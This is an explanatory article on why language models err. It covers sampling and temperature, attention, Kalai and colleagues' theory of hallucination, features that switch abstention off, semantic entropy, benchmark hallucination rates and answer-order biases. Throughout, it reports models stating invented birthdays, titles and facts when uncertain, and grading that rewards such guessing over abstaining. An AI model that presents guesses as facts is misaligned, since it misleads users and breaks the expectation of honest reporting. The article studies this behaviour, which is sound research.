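# Why language models make errors: guessing under uncertainty, losing track of the task, and other causes

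## What is an error, and how does a language model come to write one?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do programs that write software or search the web for a user. The models' output is fluent and often right, but the errors can look odd to a reader. A model may give an exact birth date for someone whose birthday no source records, or write a list that follows the instructions for a page and then stops following them.

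Researchers disagree about why language models make errors. One explanation is that the model has no clear answer available and writes a plausible one. Another is that the task influences the text less as the text gets longer. Some errors seem to fit neither explanation. Both explanations make claims about how a model produces text, so this section describes that process first. The running example is an invented request in which a user asks for twenty scientists in order of birth year, with the year beside each name, and tells the model to leave out anyone whose birth year it is unsure of. There are plenty of scientists, so the model can always pick someone else.

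### One token at a time

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the set of all tokens, called the vocabulary, stays fixed once training begins, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains. A vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model scores every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities of each token coming next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution.

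A language model outputs a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token from it. For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against saying that the model predicts the best next word.

Suppose the list has reached "Emmy Noether, 18" and only three continuations have any real chance: 82 (the right one), 84 and 79, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Aboulalaâ compares choosing a continuation to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the probabilities. Here the dart hits a wrong year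 about one time in three, even though the right year has the largest piece.

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software draws one at random. The software divides every token's score by the temperature and then applies the softmax. At temperature 0.5, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, which doubles the gaps between them, while a temperature of 2 halves the gaps.

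| Temperature | 82 (score 2) | 84 (score 1) | 79 (score 0) | Chance of a wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than one.)

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to throw no dart and take the likeliest token every time. This is greedy decoding. In the Noether case it would always produce 1882. But swap the scores of 82 and 84, and greedy decoding produces 1884 every time, while a higher temperature would at least sometimes land on the truth. Temperature does not change what the model knows, as the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) puts it. Turning it down makes a model's errors more repeatable, which is a different thing from making them rare. (Statisticians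 call the part of the error that stays the same over repeated runs bias, and the part that changes variance.)

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text, because it takes the most probable token at each step. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6, but no single continuation after it has more than 0.3, while another first token has probability 0.4 and one continuation after it has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first and produces a two-token text with a probability of at most 0.18, although the other token could have led to one with 0.36. Random sampling can draw implausible tokens, because every token in the vocabulary keeps some small probability. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, which makes the chance of drawing at least one over 500 tokens practically 100%. Decoders therefore commonly exclude the least likely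 tokens before they draw.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers from a commercial service either. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that servers process many users' requests together, and that the grouping can slightly change the arithmetic. If two tokens are nearly tied, this is enough to change which one ranks first.

### What the model has in view

After picking a token, the decoder adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, including the user's request, any supplied documents and whatever the model has written so far. The prefix is the text already in place when the decoder picks the next token. In ordinary generation, the model cannot delete what it has written. It can write a correction later, but the wrong token stays in the prefix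 and affects what follows. One token can matter a good deal. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service program in which a difference of a few tokens determines whether the software looks up an order or passes the case to a human.

A request at the top of the page affects a token far below it through attention, by which the model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a three-token context, "refund", "order" and "please". The model compares the last position with all three and gets similarity scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. After a rescaling, the same softmax as before turns these scores into weights of about 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25. The model then blends the information held at the three positions in those proportions, so "order" contributes most to the result.

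The attention weights always sum to one, so more weight on one token means less for the others. If a model spread its attention evenly, a fifteen-token instruction would get half the weight in a context of thirty tokens and less than one per cent in a context of two thousand. Real models spread it unevenly. They run many attention operations in parallel in each of many successive layers, and one operation may put nearly all its weight on the instruction while others put almost none there. The arithmetic therefore shows how an instruction could lose influence in a long text, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

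Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) called these steps a chain of thought and got models to produce them by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers now also train models to produce such chains without examples. In the scientists case, the chain might be a rough list of candidates with notes on which birth years seem safe. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a reasoning trace is a sequence of generated tokens, whether or not the user sees it. The model can therefore draw on an intermediate result when generating later tokens, whether that result is correct or not. Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that a chain that reads well doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

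### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Aboulalaâ points out that nothing in this objective refers to the world. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the training text, and typical continuations are often true, but not always. If most of the documents that mention a minor astronomer repeat the same misprinted birth year, a model that has learned the text well will give the misprint a higher probability than the correct year.

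Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but needs post-training to become a useful assistant. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), developers first continue the training on a smaller, curated set of example responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its test. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets, then gave it substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. Post-training matters for the scientists list because it affects what a model does with a doubtful name. One proposed reason why models guess is that the reward gives no credit for leaving a gap.

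### What counts as an error

The psychologist James Reason observes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that there is no agreed definition of error, though most people accept that it involves some kind of deviation. For a language model, an error is an output that departs from a stated target, such as a correct answer, a passed test or an instruction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formally divide all plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors, and which strings count as errors depends on the purpose. A misspelt greeting and a false birthday can both count. "Hallucination", the popular word for a model's plausible falsehoods, covers only some of these errors.

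The target has to be explicit because the same output can meet one target and miss another. Suppose a model is told to leave out doubtful cases. It is unsure of a botanist's birth year but writes 1858 anyway, and 1858 happens to be right. The entry is factually correct but breaks the instruction, and looking up the year would not reveal that error. For the same reason, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) ties its measure of bias to tasks with well-defined targets, where the target is the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the unit tests (small automatic checks) that a program has to pass.

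A description of an error also leaves its cause open. "The year at item 15 is wrong" describes the outcome but not the process that led the model to write that year, and several processes can produce the same outcome. James Reason makes this point about people who leave out a step in a task. The person may have left the step out of the plan, forgotten the intention, dropped the step while carrying out the plan, or overlooked the gap when checking. An observer sees the same missing step each time. Human-error research has separate vocabularies for outcomes and processes. Bolton (2017) reproduces a list of "phenotypes" of erroneous action, such as starting too early or too late, which classify what happened without explaining it. Researchers studying language models often have only the outcome to go on, and much of the disagreement comes from assuming a particular process behind it.

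### The accounts, in one list of scientists

**Guessing under uncertainty.** At item 9 the model has written the name of a little-known chemist. Its probability for the birth year is spread over 1841, 1843, 1846 and a dozen other years, with none above one in five. The model was instructed to leave this person out, but it writes 1843. Kalai and colleagues write that models "guess when uncertain, producing plausible yet incorrect statements". Uncertainty here is the spread of probability over different answers (different wordings of one answer do not count), and a guess is a pick from that spread. Neither term has to imply an inner life. The guesses may also lean the same way every time. If the model gives 1850 more probability merely because round years are common in print, it will favour 1850 on every run.

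**Loss of task focus.** Items 1 to 13 are all well-documented people, and doubtful names appear from item 14 on. The model still knows as much as it did earlier, when it passed over the same doubtful names. The instruction is also still in the context, word for word. On this account, the instruction's influence on the next token has weakened, and the growing list of names and years now has the most influence. This implies that the model would include a scientist at item 17 whom it would have left out at item 3.

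A model can also make an error when it knows the answer and remembers the task, and such errors need a separate explanation. For example, the model correctly writes in its chain of thought that Marie Curie was born in 1867, but writes 1876 in the finished list. It had put little probability on any other year, and it was still following the instruction to include only safe cases. Something went wrong between having the digits and writing them in the list.

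More than one of these accounts can apply to a single entry. At item 14, the model includes a name it should have skipped, apparently because the instruction had lost its influence, and then guesses a year for that name. If the model had followed the instruction, it would not have had to guess a year.

One process can also set off another. Suppose the request for *birth* years loses its influence halfway down the list. The probability for the next number then spreads over the scientist's years of birth, death and famous discovery, although the model would readily give any of them if asked for it specifically. Anyone who measured uncertainty at that point would find it high and might blame missing knowledge, when the error arose because the instruction had lost its influence. A bad guess can also lead to errors that look like lost focus. If the model invents 1901 as the birth year of the chemist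 at item 9, a list in order of birth has to continue from 1901, and it omits every scientist born between the chemist's real birth year and 1901. The doubtful entry also becomes part of the prefix, and the most likely continuation of a list with doubtful entries may be another doubtful entry. By item 14 the text would look like a case of lost focus, although the errors began with one bad guess.

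## Do models err because they guess when they do not know?

On 11 May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three different models for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

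According to the guessing account, the model did not know the date, so it produced a plausible one. The account must explain why pretraining yields a model that assigns non-negligible probability to wrong dates, and why the model still produces them after post-training, which developers use partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give a separate argument for each.

### Judging a statement and writing one

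The argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as the sorter. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements, and it rejects the rest. So a model that wrote with few errors would also sort well. Where sorting is hard, the model must make errors when it writes, and the theorem puts a number on how many:

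error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration δ (delta) is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the sorter wrongly accepts a tenth of all the possible false statements. Each of them has more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so together they have more than a tenth, and the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the sorter also wrongly rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If the model is calibrated, it too puts about a tenth of its probability on rejected statements. Nearly all of that probability must go to false statements, because there are few true ones and each rejected statement gets at most 1/|E|. The model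 therefore errs at least about 20% of the time when it writes, twice the sorter's 10% error rate on the pile.

The two subtracted terms are usually small. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's fit to the text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's confidence matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards.

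The theorem assumes flawless training text, so misprints and other falsehoods in the text can only add to the number of errors. The theorem does not make errors inevitable for every system. A program that answered only from a stored list and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never err. But it would imitate human text very badly, and pretraining rewards imitating human text.

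### Facts that appear once

Sorting is easy when the data has a pattern, as with spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples about a fact that appears exactly once.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. Alan Turing devised an estimate that uses the share of observations seen only once as the approximate chance that the next observation will be new. By that estimate, about one birthday question in five will concern someone whose birthday the text never gave. A model that names a date for such a person will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate on birthday questions should be at least about 20%.

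The exact bound subtracts correction terms that shrink as the training set grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million training statements and under 8% with one million. Some calibrated algorithm can provably keep errors close to the singleton rate, at about 20.1% with 100 million statements, so the bound can't be raised much.

The number of facts seen once indicates how much the text has left out. The model need not get those particular facts wrong, since it can memorise something it has seen a single time. The bound assumes that each answer is independent of everything else and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text does. Real facts are often less arbitrary. A chemist's name, country and best-known discovery narrow down the birth year, so a model can make an educated guess instead of the blind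 one the bound assumes. But users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors than the singleton rate suggests.

### Why post-training keeps the habit

A base model guesses because it imitates text in which people mostly state facts. Post-training could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests. Nine grade this way, and the tenth may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

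They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* in the question and taking away *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *p* then expects *p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

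| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first row applies to the little-known chemist in the list of scientists. The chemist's most likely birth year had a probability of at most one in five, so the model should write that year if there is no penalty and leave the chemist out if there is one. A web search would reduce the number of such cases, but the model would still have an incentive to guess whenever the search found nothing.

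The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish how closely the rewards in post-training resemble the published tests, because companies can reward abstention in training and still report right-or-wrong scores. The paper shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't compare models trained under different grading.

### What switches abstention off

Some post-training teaches models to abstain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the internal mechanism behind this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They had the model continue a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. Continuing the text as a base model would, it wrote pickleball. When they asked it the question as a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

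The researchers work with features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that they can match to a concept. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers. To check this, the researchers boosted the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess, instead of apologising. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes began its reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

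This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found internal directions that detect whether a model recognises a person or thing, and Lindsey's team confirmed and extended that result.

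This adds a missing step to the guessing account, which is that a model can guess because it relies on a signal for familiarity instead of a signal that it has the answer. It also suggests that guesses should cluster around moderately famous people, whose names appear often in the training text with few details about them. However, the evidence comes from a few prompts on one older model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, that they had to push the features well beyond their normal activity, and that boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

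### Does uncertainty predict error?

If wrong answers are guesses, a model should be measurably less certain when it gives them. The simplest measure of uncertainty is the spread of the next-token distribution, but this also reflects uncertainty about wording. A model may divide its probability among "1843", "in 1843" and "the year was 1843" even when it is certain of the year.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and used a language model to group those that meant the same thing, counting two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. They then computed the entropy over the groups, which they called semantic entropy. If ten samples all give 1843 in different words, there is one group and the entropy is zero. If four give 1843, three give 1841 and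 three give 1846, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09. High semantic entropy predicted wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of right from wrong answers, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across the models and tasks they tried, against 0.69 for entropy over wordings.

That is good evidence that many errors are guesses, but 0.79 is well short of a perfect score of 1. The method is meant to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change from one sample to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero and the method does not flag the error.

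A stricter test is whether an answer that 70% of a model's samples agree on is right about 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran et al., 2025) found that base models come very close to this on question answering, although nobody trains them to do it. This calibration broke down after reinforcement learning, and also when models wrote out a chain of thought before answering. These results agree with the GPT-4 plots, and they make it harder to use uncertainty to diagnose errors. In a base model, agreement between samples is a fair guide to how much the model knows. In a chatbot, post-training may have concentrated the probability on one answer without adding any knowledge, so the samples can agree even when the model is guessing.

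*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found that when models were unsure, some repeated the same phrase, some produced degenerate text and some invented facts. Models with more parameters, more training or instruction tuning repeated themselves less and invented facts more. Random sampling also reduced repetition but increased invented facts. Fluent false answers may therefore be a less noticeable form of the same failure that made weaker models repeat themselves.

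### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often they answer wrongly when they could have abstained. Its test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the test launched, all but three of the models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to the firm (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

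The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly, divided by the number it answers wrongly, answers partially or does not answer. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and declines 240 has a rate of 60 in 300, or 20%.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The lowest rates on the firm's running leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

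These differences don't follow how much the models know, so something else determines whether a model guesses when it doesn't know an answer. The tiny LFM3-1.7B rarely guesses, and the same is true of Gemini 4 Carbon, which came first in the firm's general ranking in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the leaderboard, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it answers about 12% of all the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

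Training is the most likely explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The improvement seems to come more from a change in when the model answers than from a change in what it knows. This fits the grading argument well, but nobody outside the companies knows what they rewarded, and the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

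In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so a change in a rate across that date may reflect the new question set. The rate is also an imperfect measure of guessing, because it includes wrong answers that a model gave with near certainty and leaves out every guess that happened to be right.

### "Shameless guesses"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explained this account for a general audience in his 2026 essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. As *Worth Reading* (2026) summarises it, models make shameless guesses because training rewards correct answers and does not penalise incorrect ones, much like an exam in which a blank earns a student nothing. Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, raised several objections, some of which concern the theory as well as the choice of words.

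The strongest objection is that training does penalise wrong guesses. One reader pointed out that a model in pretraining doesn't pick a date. It receives a penalty that depends on how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. That is correct, and it limits Alexander's claim to post-training. A model that put all its probability on one date would be penalised heavily whenever it was wrong, so its best policy is to spread its probability as widely as its uncertainty requires. The guess happens when the decoder selects one token from that distribution, which then appears in the text as if it were a fact.

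Another reader thought that a model often knows the answer but "just gets its wires crossed", because it gives the right answer when asked again. Such errors exist and need their own explanation, but a second try in the same conversation is weak evidence for them. As someone else replied, after a user objects that an answer is clearly wrong, the text is likely to continue with a different answer. Asking the question many times, each time in a new conversation, would be a better check.

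One reader disliked the word "hallucination" because it implies conscious awareness. Several preferred "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that a person produces without meaning to deceive. One cited brain-imaging studies in which true and false memories produced different neural activity even though people endorsed both equally. An internal signal of doubt can therefore exist without awareness of it, so the "can't answer" features in Claude don't by themselves show that Claude is aware of doubt. Alexander wrote in the comments that an earlier draft had also compared models to patients with Wernicke's syndrome, who confabulate. He dropped the comparison because he could not see how training would reward that kind of error.

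Readers also disputed the exam analogy, since some exams do penalize guessing. A zoology lecturer reported giving 1 point for a right answer, −0.3 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. By the formula above, answering raises the expected score when confidence exceeds 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. Under this mild penalty, guessing at random is still worthwhile with four options (a 25% chance of being right) but not with five (20%).

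### What would count against the account

If "the model was unsure" only means "the model was wrong", the guessing account can explain any error. To test the account, uncertainty must be measured independently of whether the answer was wrong.

With such a measurement, the guessing account makes definite predictions. Errors should be common on rarely mentioned facts and rare on well-known ones, such as Einstein's birthday. The probability should be spread over several answers at the point where the model commits to one. Errors should also change with incentives. Kalai and colleagues suggest giving a model the same questions under different stated confidence thresholds and comparing its accuracy and error rates. As the threshold rises from 0 to 0.9, a model that has been guessing should drop its least certain answers first, so its wrong answers should decrease faster than its right ones. If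 it abstains at random, or keeps wrong answers and drops right ones, either those errors were not guesses or the model cannot act on its own uncertainty.

Some errors would count against the explanation that models guess when they do not know. One is a wrong answer to which the model gives nearly all its probability, even though it states the right fact when asked a separate question. Another is an error that the model makes late in a long text but not early on, with items that are equally hard.

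The theorem cannot settle such cases because it covers errors of any cause. Kalai and colleagues apply it to a question about how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, which DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, got by spelling the word out. The training text was not missing any fact needed to answer. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", and has no good way to get at the letters without writing out the count. Its answers varied as guesses do, but the remedy was a better procedure rather than more knowledge.

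Answers that vary between runs do not prove that the model lacked a fact, and a model that is guessing can still favor the same answer on every run.

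## How does an uncertain model choose among possible answers?

When a model spreads its probability over several birth years, the year it writes depends on those probabilities and on the random draw. People call errors from either source "sampling error", but they need different remedies. As the Emmy Noether example showed, greedy decoding prevents an unlucky draw but doesn't help when a wrong year has the highest probability. If that year ranks first for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct, the choice is biased.

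### When the draw misses

A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more probability, and a vocabulary usually has far more tokens that would be bad continuations than good ones. For example, one good token might have a probability of 90%, while ten other good tokens share 9% and 10,000 bad tokens share the last 1%.

| Temperature | Likeliest token | Ten other good tokens | 10,000 unsuitable tokens |
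|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 18% | 42% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 99%.)

Raising a model's temperature to get more varied answers can produce mostly nonsense. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and found that their probability distributions have a sharp peak and a long tail that mixes valid and invalid tokens. Some of the tasks had a complete list of valid answers, such as naming a random US state or writing random digits. For three-digit sequences from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the paper calculated the probability of every valid sequence and found that a few were far more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare ones more likely, but it increased the probability of invalid output even more. The problem was worse for longer sequences.

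Decoders make bad draws less likely by cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens before sampling, a step called truncation. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 95% keeps the most likely token and six of the ten good alternatives. A top-k of 11 keeps exactly the good tokens, but if the next step has only one good token, the same setting also keeps ten bad ones.

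A better cutoff would help in some cases. On the US-states task, Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave the decoder the number of valid tokens at each step. When it kept only that many top-ranked tokens, its answers were fully valid and fully varied. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, but the ordinary cutoffs had stopped in the wrong place. In open-ended writing, valid and invalid tokens alternated far down the ranking, so every cutoff either lost good tokens or admitted bad ones. Unlike these tasks, a birth year has only one right answer, so the main lesson there is that a high temperature adds errors from the tail, which may not even be plausible years.

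Low temperature and truncation can also favour an answer because of how the software splits it into tokens. Suppose five scientists are equally likely to come next in the list, at 20% each. "Curie" and "Bohr" are single tokens, while "Macleod", "Macquer" and "Macintosh" all begin with the token "Mac", so the first token has a 60% chance of being "Mac". At temperature 1 without truncation, each scientist still appears a fifth of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so "Mac" rises to 82% while "Curie" and "Bohr" fall to 9% each. Macleod now has a 27% chance, three times Curie's, and a top-k of 1 would exclude Curie. The effect is probably smaller for common words, because they usually have a token of their own.

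### Where the draw matters in a chain of reasoning

A model samples thousands of tokens to write a long answer, but most of these draws have only one likely outcome. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at over a million positions. At about half of them, the entropy was below 0.01, so one token had nearly all the probability. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens. The tokens at these uncertain positions, which the researchers call forking tokens, were often words that set the direction of the next step, such as "suppose", "however" and "wait". The tokens with the lowest entropy mostly completed a word, a formula or a piece of code.

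The team then set one temperature for the forks and another for all other tokens. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. So when a model is reasoning, picking a token other than the most likely one is not always a mistake, since it can start a line of reasoning that leads to the right answer.

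They also trained models by reinforcement learning, updating the parameters using only the fifth of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Qwen3-32B scored 63.5% on the 2024 competition this way, against 55.8% when they used every token. The smaller Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way. These results show which tokens the gains from training come from, but they don't establish that wrong answers begin at forks. That would require tracing each wrong answer back to the token where it went wrong.

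Cui (2025), in *Beyond the Fork*, objects that models also make errors on tokens they are confident about. Cui compared a small model with a stronger one on hard mathematics problems, over more than 300,000 tokens, and looked for places where the small model was nearly certain but the stronger model's prediction differed sharply. These "silent errors" were more common in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a blog post about one small model, and the worst cases included formatting marks and openings such as "First", where two models can differ without either being wrong. But the objection is sound in principle, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong token.

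### When the likeliest answer is wrong

Testers can detect biased choices in multiple-choice questions by reordering the options. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, shifting the options by one letter each time. All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not affect their answers. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the original order. It was accurate when the right answer was at A but did worse than random guessing when the right answer was at any other letter. Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, was about equally accurate at every letter.

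Moving the options should not help a model that lacks the fact. Ali therefore counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with the right option in each of the four positions. A model that guessed A 90% of the time and each other letter 3.3% of the time would do this on about one question in 30,000 (0.9 × 0.033 × 0.033 × 0.033), while a model that guessed each letter equally often would do it on one in 256.

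Random sampling can also make a model appear to prefer a particular answer letter. Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If a tester uses the same seed for every question, a number that selects B on one question will tend to select B on others. Ali found that a single model's errors clustered when questions shared a seed, but detected no clustering when each answer had its own seed.

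Larger models have milder letter preferences. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 48 graduate-level science questions. Both models settled on D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was placed there, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions in their original order. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 46% to 39% and the smaller model's from 50% to 29%, though 48 questions are too few for precise estimates. In Ding's main data, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time, and chance variation between samples can't explain errors repeated so consistently.

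Some experiments isolate a model's preferences by using questions with no right answer. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers asked models to choose randomly between two words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "moon" and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun", while Qwen 3 tended to pick whichever word came first.

Irrelevant material in the prompt can also make a model's answer resemble it, an effect known as anchoring. When Ali put five solved questions at the top of the prompt, Llama-3-8B copied their answer letters, but Qwen2.5-7B did not. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence written in cipher and instead produced a sentence about decryption. Words such as "cipher" and "decode" in the instructions had made related words more likely in the answer.

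### Frequent words and famous names

Pretraining makes common text probable, which can affect tasks where it should not matter how common the text is. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher. The model decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. In the 2023 version of the work, the worst decodings were often well-known sayings or quotations, because the model had extracted little from the cipher and produced familiar text instead.

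OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, did much better overall. But *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Newer models have since replaced these, but the pattern still appears in some tests. *The Shared Word* (November 2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles that tested GPT-5.6 among other models, found that familiar answers were easier for the models. This result calls for caution because familiar answers were also easier for people, and a solver may simply know more about a common word.

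*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) kept each question fixed and changed only the wrong options, measuring their popularity by Wikipedia page views. With random wrong options, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63%. When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, their accuracy fell to 59% and 55%. Both did slightly better than with random wrong options when the right answer was the most popular.

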